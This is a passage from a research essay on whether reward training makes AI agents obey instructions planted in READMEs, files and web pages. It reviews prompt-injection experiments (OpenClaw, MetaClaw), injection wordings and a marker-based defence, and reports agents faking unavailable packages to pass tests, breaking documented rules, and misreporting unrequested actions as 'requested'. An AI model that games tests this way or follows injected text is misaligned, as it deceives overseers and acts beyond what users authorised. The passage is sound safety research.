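Feedback from failed attempts can matter even more than written instructions. *BootstrapAgent* (2026) reports tests of a setup agent with one component removed at a time. Removing the step that explores the repository lowered success by 20 to 32 points on three benchmarks, while removing repairs based on execution traces lowered it by 55 to 70 points. Exploring the repository involves much more than reading the README, so even the smaller drop overstates the value of the README alone. Agents that repair a setup using its error messages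 need written instructions less.

The documentation can also be wrong. According to *BootstrapAgent*, some repositories omit the required Python version or give inconsistent setup details in different files, which leads the agent to choose the wrong environment at the start. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, built a benchmark of such faults by inserting errors into correct READMEs. To check that each error mattered, they had a fairly weak model write a setup script from the faulty README and discarded the error if the script worked. They avoided stronger models because those might silently correct the mistake. To succeed on the resulting tasks, an agent should have to notice the error rather than follow the README to the letter. The agents they tested could often locate the error but struggled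 to repair it.

Agents do not seem to verify what documentation says much as they work. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found that coding agents were about a quarter as likely as usual to run a test immediately after consulting documentation. This is a correlation, and agents may read documentation at a stage when there is nothing to test.

In some setup tasks, following a correct and honest instruction prevents the agent from passing. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) built repositories that need a package the agent cannot obtain, so the tests can pass only if the agent writes a fake replacement or alters the tests. In one experiment, the repository's guide for contributors, CONTRIBUTING.md, had a rule against replacements and an instruction to report that setup was impossible. The agent broke the rule in 21 of 24 runs.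 When the file contained neutral text instead, the agent faked the package in all 24 runs.

Many of these agents never opened the file, so not all of them knowingly disobeyed. But when the harness displayed the file at the first step, 9 of 12 runs still ended with a fake package. Putting the rule in the system prompt helped only somewhat. One agent cited the rule, then justified the fake package as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround."

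These runs involved only one model and one harness, but the incentive is clear. A reward for passing tests would give 1 to a run that broke the rule and 0 to a run that obeyed it. Matter also built a control repository that a documented preparation script could set up, and the agents succeeded in every graded run on it. So the same reward would encourage an agent both to follow a useful setup script and to break a rule that prevents the tests from passing.

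### Written procedures for specialist and web tasks

Written guidance helps most in work that models know less well. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, which are folders containing an instruction file and sometimes scripts or reference material. It tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without expert-prepared skills. The skills could describe how to handle a type of problem but could not contain the solution to the task itself. They raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, with a gain of 28.8 points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering.

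This average probably overstates the benefit on typical tasks, because the benchmark's reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The benefit also depends on the quality of the text. When agents wrote their own skills and then used them, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than without skills. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents searched a collection of 34,000 skills. When the collection left out the skills that people had prepared for the tasks, the agents' performance approached the level without skills.

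Results on websites are mixed. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks with and without short written procedures, which were available for 143 of the tasks. To find a shop's best-selling products, for example, the procedure was to open the bestsellers report, set the period to a month, enter the dates and run it. After people corrected the grading, the success rate was 1.8 percentage points higher with the procedures when the agent could take 15 actions, and 3.6 points higher when it could take 25. Neither difference was statistically significant. With 25 actions, the agent completed 20 tasks that it had failed without the procedures, but failed 14 that it had completed without them.

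Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WebRetriever*, found a larger effect from giving agents operation manuals. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 40.9% to 49.2%, and Claude 4.5's from 31.3% to 39.7%. On a second set of tasks that normally comes with manuals, removing them lowered success rates by about as much. A language model wrote these manuals from successful runs of the same tasks, and people corrected some of the manuals. They were therefore much closer to a known solution than ordinary website help is.

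In both web experiments, the researchers gave the guidance directly to the agent, so it was closer to a user's instructions than to text found in the environment. Neither experiment tested directions on the page itself. Unlike a manual, such directions can be essential. For example, AgentDyn, a prompt-injection benchmark, includes tasks that an agent can't finish without following them.

### Which training tasks would reward obedience

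The table below uses the measured differences to roughly estimate the push from each kind of task, assuming that the agent obeys 60% of the time and that the whole difference comes from obeying. The benefit of obeying, *s*₁ − *s*₀, is then the measured difference divided by 0.6, and the push is *p*(1 − *p*) times that benefit.

| Task and text | Success with the text minus success without it | Implied benefit of obeying | Push towards obeying |
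|---|---|---|---|
| The README example | +30 points | +50 points | 0.120 |
| Specialist tasks with expert-written skills | +16.6 points | +27.7 points | 0.066 |
| Web tasks with manuals based on successful runs (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | +8.3 points | +13.8 points | 0.033 |
| Web tasks with short procedures, 25 actions | +3.6 points | +6.0 points | 0.014 |
| Fixing issues with developers' context files | +2.4 points | +4.0 points | 0.010 |

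When an agent fixes issues on a machine that is already set up, the push toward following instructions in files is less than a tenth as strong as in the README example, and it could be zero. The same is true of any task whose file mostly contains conventions that the tests don't check. These tasks give premise 2 little support.

Training should reward obedience when the agent starts from a clean machine, the documentation is correct and the necessary command is hard to guess. The setup tasks used to train *PIPer* could include such cases, although no study here separately measures how much the README helps. Training should also reward obedience on tasks that require specialist procedures or directions from a particular page. When the directions are wrong, or a legitimate rule prevents the tests from passing, training rewards disobedience instead. Premise 2 is therefore true of some training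 tasks and false of others, and the overall effect on obedience depends on how many of each kind a developer uses.

All of these studies tested agents after training, and the benefit of following written instructions may shrink during training as a model learns to manage without them. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that models have seen so much Python that a context file may have little to add; less common languages could be different. But weaker models do not always gain more from written guidance. On *SkillsBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had both the lowest success rate without skills and the smallest gain from them, at 4.1 points. The studies also cannot show whether task training taught the agents to follow instructions, since an agent that uses a tool because a file mentions it may have done so before that training.

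## Whether the agent learns to obey the text or to serve the user

An agent that follows a README's instruction to run ./setup.sh and then fixes the test has done what its developers hoped. Enough successes like this will make it follow setup instructions more readily. How they affect its response to other instructions depends on the general rule it learns from them. Premise 3 is that this rule takes no account of who wrote an instruction or whether the user authorised it.

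### Three rules that earn the same reward

At least three rules would lead an agent to run the setup script:

- The obedience rule is to carry out any instruction in the text. This is the source-blind rule.
- The evidence rule is to treat the text as evidence about how to finish the user's task, and to do whatever seems most likely to finish it.
- The authorisation rule is to carry out an instruction if the user authorised it, explicitly or by clear implication, and otherwise to leave it alone.

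If every instruction in the training tasks is useful and one the user would expect the agent to follow, all three rules lead to the same actions and the same rewards, so the reward favours none of them.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem that two settings of a network's weights can both perform well in training but behave differently in new situations. Which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights, and partly on the network's inductive biases, or its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others.

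Real training tasks will include some on which the rules disagree, but a few exceptions do little against a general habit. Suppose the agent has a single habit of obeying, which it acts on 60% of the time. Obeying raises success by 50 points in 999 tasks out of 1,000 and lowers it by 50 points in the other one. The average push on the habit is

0.6 × 0.4 × (0.999 × 0.5 − 0.001 × 0.5) ≈ 0.1198

compared with 0.12 if there were no exceptions. Training can discourage obedience in the exceptional case only if the model already treats that case as different, and whether it does is the point in dispute.

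When documentation has ordinary faults, task-completion rewards favour the evidence rule in particular. If a README is out of date, an agent following the obedience rule runs the obsolete command. An agent following the authorisation rule runs it too, because a user who asks for a repair implicitly approves of the project's own instructions. An agent following the evidence rule tries something else once it sees that the command is wrong. Matter's repositories are a starker case, because their tests could pass only if the agent broke a rule in the contributors' guide.

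No outcome reward can favour the authorisation rule over a perfect version of the evidence rule. During training, the grader's check is the only measure of whether the agent finished the task. An agent that always took the action most likely to pass the check would earn the highest possible average reward on any set of tasks, so an agent that also respected the user's authorisation could at best match it.

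### Five instructions that separate the rules

In the table below, the user has asked the agent to fix a failing test, except in the web example. There, the user wants last month's invoice from an online account, and the agent can read the user's mailbox.

| What the agent reads | Obedience rule | Evidence rule | Authorisation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A README gives a command that installs the project's packages | Runs it | Runs it if packages are missing | Runs it |
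| A README tells the agent to star the project on GitHub | Stars it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| An error message names a command that repairs the database | Runs it | Runs it if the repair seems likely to work | Runs it if it affects only test data; otherwise asks |
| A web page says to enter a code sent by e-mail | Finds the code and enters it | Does the same if the invoice seems to require it | Does the same if the user wanted it to log in to this site and use the mailbox for that; otherwise asks |
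| A code comment says to delete an old settings file | Deletes it | Deletes it if that seems to help the test pass | Deletes it if the request clearly covers this; otherwise asks |

The install command is the only one of the five on which the three rules normally agree, and it is also the one most like the helpful instructions in ordinary coding tasks. But if the user had asked only for a summary of the README, an agent following the obedience rule would still install the packages, while an agent following either of the other rules would not.

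The evidence and authorisation rules both lead the agent to decline the request for a star, but for different reasons. Under the evidence rule, the agent has no reason to star the project because doing so doesn't repair a test. Under the authorisation rule, it declines because a star is a public endorsement from the user's account that the user never asked for. But if the README claimed that the installer worked only for accounts that had starred the project, an agent following the evidence rule would add the star if it believed the claim, while an agent following the authorisation rule would check with the user first.

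Training conditions can hide the difference between obeying the text and serving the user. Suppose the repair command rebuilds the database from scratch. In a disposable training container, the test passes and nobody loses anything, but on the user's own computer the command might erase real records. OpenAI wants its models to behave differently in a disposable sandbox than on a personal computer, and to assume that side effects are real unless told otherwise, even when the models are probably in training. A grader that checks only whether the test passes doesn't reward that caution.

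Genuine login pages often require a code from an e-mail, which protects the account from strangers. Entering the code looks just as necessary on a fraudulent copy of the page, so an agent following the evidence rule could hand it over. OpenAI gives a similar example in which a user states their income and social security number and asks whether they qualify for an American tax credit. The agent finds a web page offering instant verification at an address that includes both figures. The agent should keep looking for a legitimate source, even though visiting the address may look like the quickest way to answer.

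Deleting the settings file is the hardest case, because it is unclear whether the user has authorised it. Under OpenAI's rules, a coding request gives some authority to relevant code comments, but the model should also minimise side effects such as deleting a user's files. The answer depends largely on whether the project's version history contains another copy. The evidence rule is simpler but riskier, because the agent deletes the old file if it causes the test to fail, even if another program still needs it.

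The evidence rule can also lead an agent to do too little. A user who says "follow the project's conventions" has authorised its commit message format, but an agent that equates finishing the task with passing the tests may ignore that format.

### An agent that followed its guide in the wrong direction

An experiment from DeepMind shows that an agent can learn to follow a guide without any reward for following. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained an agent to move around a simulated landscape and enter coloured spheres in a repeating order. The order changed between episodes, and the agent had to discover it. Entering the correct next sphere earned +1, and entering a wrong one earned -1. Five spheres have 24 possible cycles, and only two were correct, one the reverse of the other, so a randomly chosen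 cycle had a one in twelve chance of being right.

In the same landscape, a scripted expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order. The bot sometimes vanished during an episode, so the agent did better if it remembered the bot's route. The agent's reward depended only on its own visits, but a second training objective had it predict the bot's position, which encouraged it to keep track of the bot.

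The agent learned to follow the bot and to repeat the route after the bot had gone. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle it completed went in the direction the bot had shown. In an easy version of the task, with four spheres in a small flat world, the agent relied on following the bot at first, but later learned to find the order by trial and error and scored well with or without the bot. In the notation of premise 2, *s*₀ had caught up with *s*₁. When the researchers made the worlds harder as the agent improved, it continued to rely on the bot.

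The researchers then had the bot take incorrect routes. The agent kept following the bot when it switched to an incorrect route halfway through an episode. When the bot showed an incorrect route from the start and then disappeared, the agent repeated that route alone.

Shah and colleagues measured how much reward an agent could lose this way, using an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent followed it and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, which would usually earn 0 or 1. The agent that followed the anti-expert could observe its past rewards, so it had the information to notice the mistake. Ideally, it would have followed the anti-expert until the first penalty and then explored for itself.

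This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal, even though the training reward was correct. Shah and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary incompetence. The agent got stuck when they turned its observations upside down, but when it followed the anti-expert, it steered skilfully around obstacles to one wrong sphere after another, and so did worse than if it had done nothing.

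Bhoopchand and colleagues found the behaviour unsurprising, because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. They hypothesised that training it with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones whose objectives differ from its own, would teach it which experts to copy and when to explore by itself. They did not test this.

A simpler experiment by Shah and colleagues supports the idea. In a small grid world, an agent earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned no reward, but they protected the agent from monsters. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters nearby. When these agents were run for 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like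 agents trained on 200.

The agents from the short episodes only partly adopted the mistaken goal. They collected too many shields but also some apples. A coding agent could likewise learn a mixture of rules, obeying most of what it reads but resisting requests that look strange.

The bot's route has the same role as a README, since following it was the easiest way to earn a reward for something else. The behaviour Shah and colleagues wanted matches the evidence rule, which treats the route as good evidence until penalties contradict it. Nothing in the experiment corresponds to a user's authorisation, and the agent was a small network with no earlier training on human language. The result therefore shows that rewards for an agent's own success can produce indiscriminate following, but it is weak evidence of how likely a language model is to learn the same thing. Shah and colleagues note that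 they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so how often it occurs is unknown. The bot-following agent is not one of those examples, since it came from a project with a different aim.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want models to do

Developers do not rely on task rewards alone to settle which rule a model learns. OpenAI trains its models on an instruction hierarchy, a ranking that determines which instruction prevails when two conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it formally. The system message ranks highest, followed by the developer's, the user's and finally the output of tools. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*. Working down from the top,

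*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if some response satisfies both, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model therefore honours a lower-ranked instruction when it is compatible with everything above it, and ignores it when it is not.

This is weaker than the authorisation rule. An agent can repair the test as the user asked and also star the project as the README asked, so the two instructions do not conflict, and an agent following the definition literally would add the star. The hierarchy would prevent this only if a higher-ranked message conflicted with the README's instruction, such as a system prompt that prohibited changes to the user's online accounts. Users rarely think to prohibit everything a stranger might ask for. OpenAI presumably does not intend the literal reading, since Guo and colleagues call tool messages untrusted and want models to ignore instructions that attackers plant in them.

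The Model Spec avoids the problem by giving tool outputs no authority of their own. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells the model to first list the instructions that might apply, and to include text from a tool only if someone with authority has delegated some of it to that source. A user who asks the agent to fix a test delegates authority to the README's setup steps, but it is hard to see how that could extend to a line in the README asking the agent to star the repository.

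OpenAI also requires an agreed "scope of autonomy" that defines what the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must ask. The agent may not exceed this scope even if that seems best for the user. This prevents the main danger of the evidence rule, which is that the agent could do something useful that the user never permitted. If an instruction is neither clearly intended nor clearly risky, the agent should act on its best guess and state its assumption prominently in the final answer.

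*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, reaches a similar position in a different way. It distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from everyone else in a conversation. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Tool results, documents and search results are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but decide what to do from its principals' guidance. The same applies to reports from other copies of Claude working under its direction.

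Both companies also want their models to trust some sources more than others. Askell and colleagues would have Claude normally trust the output of a well-established programming tool but be sceptical of a low-quality website. OpenAI spells out more, naming particular kinds of file that a coding request covers, while Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules and leaves more for Claude to infer from what its principals want.

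The authorisation rule requires more than treating an instruction as information. An agent following the evidence rule also treats the line about the e-mail code as information, and concludes that it should enter the code. The protection comes from the second step, determining what the user would permit. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as these documents describe.

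### Whether authorisation is easier for a capable model to learn

The bot-following agent began training with no concept of a user or a stranger. Developers train a language model on a vast amount of human writing, in which people constantly treat a request from their employer differently from a notice on a wall, and also on conversations that label the user's messages. Askell and colleagues expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because so much of its training text comes from people. People who follow setup guides for years do not usually become willing to send their employer's passwords to anyone who asks. If the model already represents who asked for what, it may likewise need less training to learn the authorisation rule than to form a new habit of obeying everything.

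This is a serious objection to premise 3. Several rules can earn the same reward without being equally likely to be learned. Shah and colleagues say that inductive biases will usually make one outcome much more likely than the other, and that their account cannot predict which. The argument that the agent learns the obedience rule therefore needs a further reason to think that training favours it.

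One such reason is that a model can have a concept without using it. If every instruction in training is legitimate, checking whether the user authorised an instruction never changes the reward. The check also takes extra work, because the model has to compare the instruction with the user's request, while obeying requires only the instruction. Shah and colleagues found a small example of an unused concept in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks the user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although its prompt included an instruction to give the result once it knew all the values. Gopher surely had the concept of a number, but it still copied the broader pattern of asking first.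 It is far weaker than current models, though, and it learned the pattern from a prompt rather than from rewards.

The training setup can also remove the distinction the model would need between the user's instructions and text from other sources. In the loop used by Gandhi and colleagues, the output of each command arrives as the next user message. A model that had learned to obey users and distrust other sources would receive the README's text as if the user had sent it. Rewards for acting on that text could then strengthen obedience to other sources without weakening the model's concept of a user.

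Askell and colleagues report that narrow training often also affects a model's broader understanding of itself. They worry, for example, that a rigid rule about recommending professional help could teach Claude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Rewards for following READMEs might teach a model that it uses documentation to help its user, or that it does what files say. Both descriptions fit the training, but only the second is dangerous. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents learned to carry out instructions nobody had authorised, so the concepts a model has before training do not always keep it from learning the dangerous one.

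The objection gives more reason to doubt that the agent learns the obedience rule than to believe that it learns the authorisation rule. A capable model can predict that starring a project will not repair a test, and the reward favours using that prediction. It can also classify a login code as private, but if entering the code always completed the task in training, the reward did not favour checking whose page it was on. Premise 3 may therefore hold only for instructions that seem useful. An attacker would then need to make the planted instruction look like a way to finish the user's task.

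## Experiments that measure obedience before and after reward training

Premise 4 is that an agent which learned to follow instructions in its training tasks will also follow an attacker's. The most direct way to test this is to measure how often a model carries out injected instructions, train it with task rewards, and measure again. Wang and colleagues came closest to this design, but their agents learned from a user's approval rather than a test suite.

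### Learning from a user's approval

Wang and colleagues studied OpenClaw, a personal agent that reads files, sends messages and acts in its user's accounts. In the adaptation phase, a simulated user always authorises the task written in the text. The user thanks the agent if it completed every requested action, and otherwise names the missing one and asks it to try again. In the test phase, the agent reads new texts with similar instructions, but the user asks only for a report or a summary. One test item is a memo about replacing security certificates that ends with an instruction to create a file named output_200.txt.

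The agents learned through one of two programs. OpenClaw-RL updates the model's weights by reinforcement learning. The original model scores each of the agent's turns based on what came next, either a tool result or the user's reply. Each run made 64 updates on conversations drawn from a pool of 48 texts. MetaClaw doesn't change the weights. After each conversation, a separate model, GPT-5.2, writes up to three skills, short procedures with a note on when to use them. MetaClaw adds some of these to the agent's system prompt in later conversations. Each collection of skills came from 12 conversations.

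The table gives the attack success rate on new texts, in per cent, before and after reinforcement learning.

| What the agent reads | What the user asks for | Injected instruction | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-OSS-120B | Inkling-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local file | Report its contents | Create a file in a hidden folder | 0.0 → 3.3 | 21.7 → 77.5 | 3.3 → 2.5 |
| File in an online drive | Report its contents | Create another drive file | 0.0 → 0.0 | 13.3 → 95.0 | 4.2 → 5.0 |
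| E-mail | Send a colleague a summary | Add a third colleague to a channel | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 7.5 → 7.5 |
| Chat post | Summarise it | Message an unrelated colleague | 0.0 → 77.5 | 0.8 → 60.0 | 0.0 → 15.0 |
| Chat post | Send a colleague a summary | Add a third colleague to another channel | 5.8 → 11.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Mean | | | 1.2 → 18.5 | 7.2 → 46.5 | 3.0 → 6.0 |

Mean attack success rose for every model, by 3.0 to 39.3 percentage points. It rose in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and four of those account for about nine-tenths of the total increase. Written skills had a larger and more widespread effect, raising the mean by 14.0 to 48.8 points and increasing attack success in 15 of 20 combinations, which include those for a fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-120B again had the largest rise, from 4.7% to 53.5%.

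Wang and colleagues also tested the agents on the texts from the adaptation phase, with user requests that either did or did not ask for the embedded drive task. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-OSS-120B completed the task 64.7% of the time when the user asked for it and 8.8% of the time when the user did not. Afterwards it completed the task every time in both cases.

The attack success rate can rise abruptly during training. In a separate run on the drive task, GPT-OSS-120B's rate rose from 27.5% after 24 updates to 75.0% after 32. The agent now obeyed the instruction in 19 more of the 40 test documents, and still obeyed it in all those where it had before. The rate then stayed above 80% until the end of training.

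Learning also changed how well the agents did authorised work. GPT-OSS-120B never obeyed the injected instruction in the e-mail task, but after training the share of user-authorised e-mail tasks it carried out fell from 95.4% to 5.7%. With written skills, GPT-OSS-20B sent the summary the user wanted in 97.5% of test conversations, up from 44.2%. It also added a colleague to a channel without permission in 62.5% of those conversations, which a developer who tracked only the user's task would have missed.

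### How much the result depends on the order of training

The results in the previous table come from one ordering of the training conversations. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other orderings. The table below shows the mean attack success rate over the five tasks, in per cent, and the last column shows the average rise over the three orderings.

| Model | Before | First order | Second order | Third order | Average rise (points) |
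|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.2 | 18.5 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.2 | 46.5 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 17.0 |
| Inkling-Small | 3.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 4.8 |

The mean rose in all nine runs in the table, which would be surprising if training had no effect. The increases ranged from less than one point, in two runs, to 39.3 points. Results on individual tasks also varied. On the local-file task, GPT-OSS-120B ended at 77.5% in the first order, 82.5% in the second and 10.0% in the third, where it finished lower than it started.

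In the second order, GPT-OSS-120B often got stuck in a loop on the drive task until it reached a time or context limit. It completed none of the authorised tasks either, so its low attack success there does not indicate resistance. Across all three orders, attack success rose at least once in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The same approving user can therefore produce an agent that obeys almost everything or one that has barely changed, depending on which conversations come first.

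### How this differs from task-completion training

The incentive to obey was far stronger than in most coding tasks. The user approved only if the agent had carried out the embedded task, so *s*₁ was close to 100% and *s*₀ was zero, in the notation of premise 2. By comparison, Gloaguen and colleagues' tests of developers' context files implied a benefit of about 4 percentage points.

However, most of these agents had little left to learn, since the three models already completed between 92% and 99% of authorised embedded tasks on average before training. In the chat-message task, Qwen3.8-27B already completed all the authorised embedded tasks, yet training raised its obedience to unauthorised ones from zero to 77.5%. GRPO makes no update when every attempt in a group succeeds, so training on the authorised conversations would have changed the model very little.

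Unlike GRPO, OpenClaw-RL uses each turn's score directly as the advantage, without comparing it with other attempts, so an approved turn becomes more likely even if the agent would have done the same thing anyway. With unlimited samples, the missing baseline would not affect the average update. But these runs made only 64 small updates, and the extra noise from having no baseline may explain both the large change in Qwen3.8-27B and some of the variation between orders. This is a reason to doubt that GRPO would produce effects of the same size from the same conversations.

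The wording of the requests also matters. The explicit authorisation gave the agent a clear sign of when to obey, but in many runs the agent began to ignore it. Ordinary coding tasks often lack such a sign because the user may never mention the README. These training examples resemble attacks in that respect, which could make the habit of obeying instructions in files transfer more easily.

A setup instruction in a README helps with the user's request, but creating output_200.txt has nothing to do with summarising a memo. OpenClaw could earn approval only by following instructions whether or not they helped with the task. A coding agent can earn its reward by following only the instructions that seem useful, so it may learn this narrower rule, which would lead it to ignore the instruction to create output_200.txt.

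### Controls with written skills

To find out why attack success rises, Wang and colleagues varied the feedback given to one model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the local-file task. They ran these controls with written skills but not with weight updates.

| Conversations the skills came from | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| 12 authorised tasks, with praise for carrying them out | 35.8% |
| The same 12 requests, with criticism for carrying them out | 0.0% |
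| 12 requests to read a text that contains no task | 0.0% |
| The 12 praised tasks, plus 12 requests to read a text that contains no task | 35.0% |
| The 12 praised tasks, plus 12 requests to read a text that contains a task, with praise for leaving it undone | 5.8% |

Ordinary reading practice made almost no difference, because it included no instructions that the agent should ignore. Adding conversations with such instructions removed most of the increase in obedience. In those conversations, only the user's request consistently distinguished the tasks to carry out from the tasks to leave undone. Authorisation conflation predicts this pattern.

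Each figure comes from a single collection of skills, though, and attack success rates vary a lot between collections. For the same model and task, the three orders in the main experiment led to rates of 0%, 95.0% and 62.5%. The difference between 35.0% and 5.8% could therefore partly reflect what GPT-5.2 happened to write.

The text of the skills is stronger evidence. One skill in the collection behind GPT-OSS-120B's high rate on the drive task is an instruction to turn a file's directives into a checklist and carry them out, with no step for checking what the user asked for. In four of the 60 collections across all models, tasks and orders, the skills that reached the agent included a rule to ask the user first. Agents with those four collections obeyed no injected instructions and still completed at least 94.4% of the authorised tasks. None of the collections that raised attack success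 had such a rule.

Skills can also teach obedience by example. For the drive task, Qwen3.8-27B received six skills on how to format its replies. None told it to execute instructions, but each illustrated the format with a reply in which the agent had created the file that the text asked for. With these skills, the agent obeyed 45.0% of injected instructions.

These findings explain the written skills better than reinforcement learning. In MetaClaw, a language model reads a few conversations and writes a general rule. Reinforcement learning updates the weights without writing a rule, so the habit it produces may not match the rule GPT-5.2 would write from the same examples.

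### Other wordings and more harmful requests

An attacker is unlikely to copy the exact phrasing from training, so Wang and colleagues varied the wording and position of the injected instruction. They tested two versions of Qwen3.8-27B that had learned the local-file task, one through reinforcement learning and one through skills. Attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time when the instruction was a direct command, an item in a to-do list or a conditional request. With the instruction at the start of the document, the success rate was 95.0% for both versions. Hiding it in a code comment reduced the rate to 37.5% after reinforcement learning and 57.5% with skills, compared with zero before learning.

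When the line imitated a system message, the agent trained by reinforcement learning obeyed it 55.0% of the time. The agent with skills never obeyed it because it recognised the imitation. It had no such defence against a plain request, so an attacker would do better not to claim any authority.

The injected action in these tests was always the same kind of file creation. To test more harmful actions, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B seven skills that encourage execution, all written by GPT-5.2 after harmless conversations. They tried 27 instructions, such as deleting a file, inventing a calendar event or adding an outsider to a confidential channel. The agent complied in 119 of 162 conversations, compared with 1 of 162 without the skills. The researchers had picked the skills for this test and chosen the 27 instructions after a first round of screening, so the proportion is a poor estimate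 of compliance with harmful instructions in general. The result does show that the habit can extend to actions that never occurred in training. The researchers did not run this test on an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

Marking the source of a text helped only partly. A further test enclosed every tool output in markers and added a rule to the system prompt against following instructions inside them unless the user had asked. This lowered attack success from 95.0% to 37.5% after reinforcement learning, and from 97.5% to 47.5% with skills. Both agents still completed every authorised task. In some failures, the agent attributed the instruction to the user despite the markers, reporting that it had created the file "as requested" when the user had asked only about the contents.

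### Task rewards that wear down earlier restraint

Developers normally give a model some resistance to unwanted instructions before agent training begins, so premise 4 also requires task rewards to weaken this resistance. The search-agent study by Yang and colleagues is relevant here. It trained three Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion, using outcome rewards based on output format and an exact match with the correct answer.

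The researchers then tested the models on 1,170 harmful requests, such as one about laundering money. Without any special prompt, the trained models' refusal scores were within a point of the originals'. The trained models usually turned the request into a harmless search, for example for the legal consequences of money laundering. But when a short prompt such as "I need to search for more information" made them search before they could refuse, the safety scores of their search queries were up to 68.6% lower than the original model's for Qwen and 69.6% lower for Llama. Over 200 training steps, accuracy on ordinary questions rose as the safety of these queries fell.

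Rewards for harmless tasks can evidently weaken a restraint that none of the training examples involve. But the harmful requests came from the user, not from retrieved pages, so the experiment did not test obedience to environment text. Yang and colleagues' explanation is also specific to search. A query that closely repeats the user's question tends to find the right answer, so the reward favours repeating the question, and repeating a harmful question produces a harmful query. They trained each of their 16 configurations only once, although the effect appeared in all of them.

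Reinforcement learning may not be necessary for this erosion. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a similar pattern after supervised training, in which models imitate examples of harmless agent tasks. Training Gemini 2.0 Flash on code-generation examples raised its success on a benchmark of ordinary tasks by 33%. It also raised the share of harmful coding tasks it completed by 28% and lowered its refusals by 17%. Here too the user made the harmful request. If practising agent tasks is enough to make a model more willing to act, comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning will overstate the reward's effect by including the effect of practice.

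### False claims in search results

Other studies test whether training changes how much an agent believes what it reads. Belief and obedience may share a cause, since both let text from the environment determine what the agent does.

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added paraphrased copies of a false claim to a search corpus that still contained the correct source. With eight copies, Search-R1, the search agent of Jin and colleagues, gave up 66% of the answers it had previously got right. The model it was trained from gave up 61%. The researchers also repeated the training themselves, and the resulting agents gave up 63% to 69%. Training had a much larger effect on how often the models declined to answer. When the researchers deleted the correct source, the original model declined 47% of the time, and the trained models declined only 3% to 14% of the time. An exact-match reward gives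 zero for both a refusal and a wrong answer, so an agent can't lower its score by guessing instead of declining.

The agents deferred to the copies mostly because they stopped searching too early. The copies filled the top search results, and the agents answered as soon as they found a passage containing an answer. When they found the correct source, eight copies misled them no more often than one did. The reward for finishing had taught the agents to stop at the first adequate text, which is a different fault from treating every text as authoritative.

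*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which outcome training made a model more sensitive to the source of a text. Its fact-checking agents see labels rating how trustworthy each source is. Swapping the labels may change an agent's confidence but should not change its verdict. GRPO training of an 8-billion-parameter model raised the share of verdicts that changed after a swap from 10.5% to 15.0% in the main setting, and raised it in every other setting too. Accuracy stayed about the same. The reward did not include trust, so the model had learned to rely on the labels indirectly. This result runs counter to a simple version of the argument, which would predict that task rewards teach agents to ignore the source. However, an attacker might be able to forge such labels.

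Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, compared ordinary versions of Qwen3 with versions that reason at length before answering. When the researchers planted plausible errors in search results, the larger ordinary model repeated them in 75.7% of its answers and the larger reasoning model in 57.7%. For the smaller pair, the figures were 81.9% and 63.1%. Reasoning also helped with the other two tools tested. In this model family, heavy training on reasoning is therefore associated with less deference to tools, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the training from the benefit of more time to think.

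### Web agents that completed more tasks under attack

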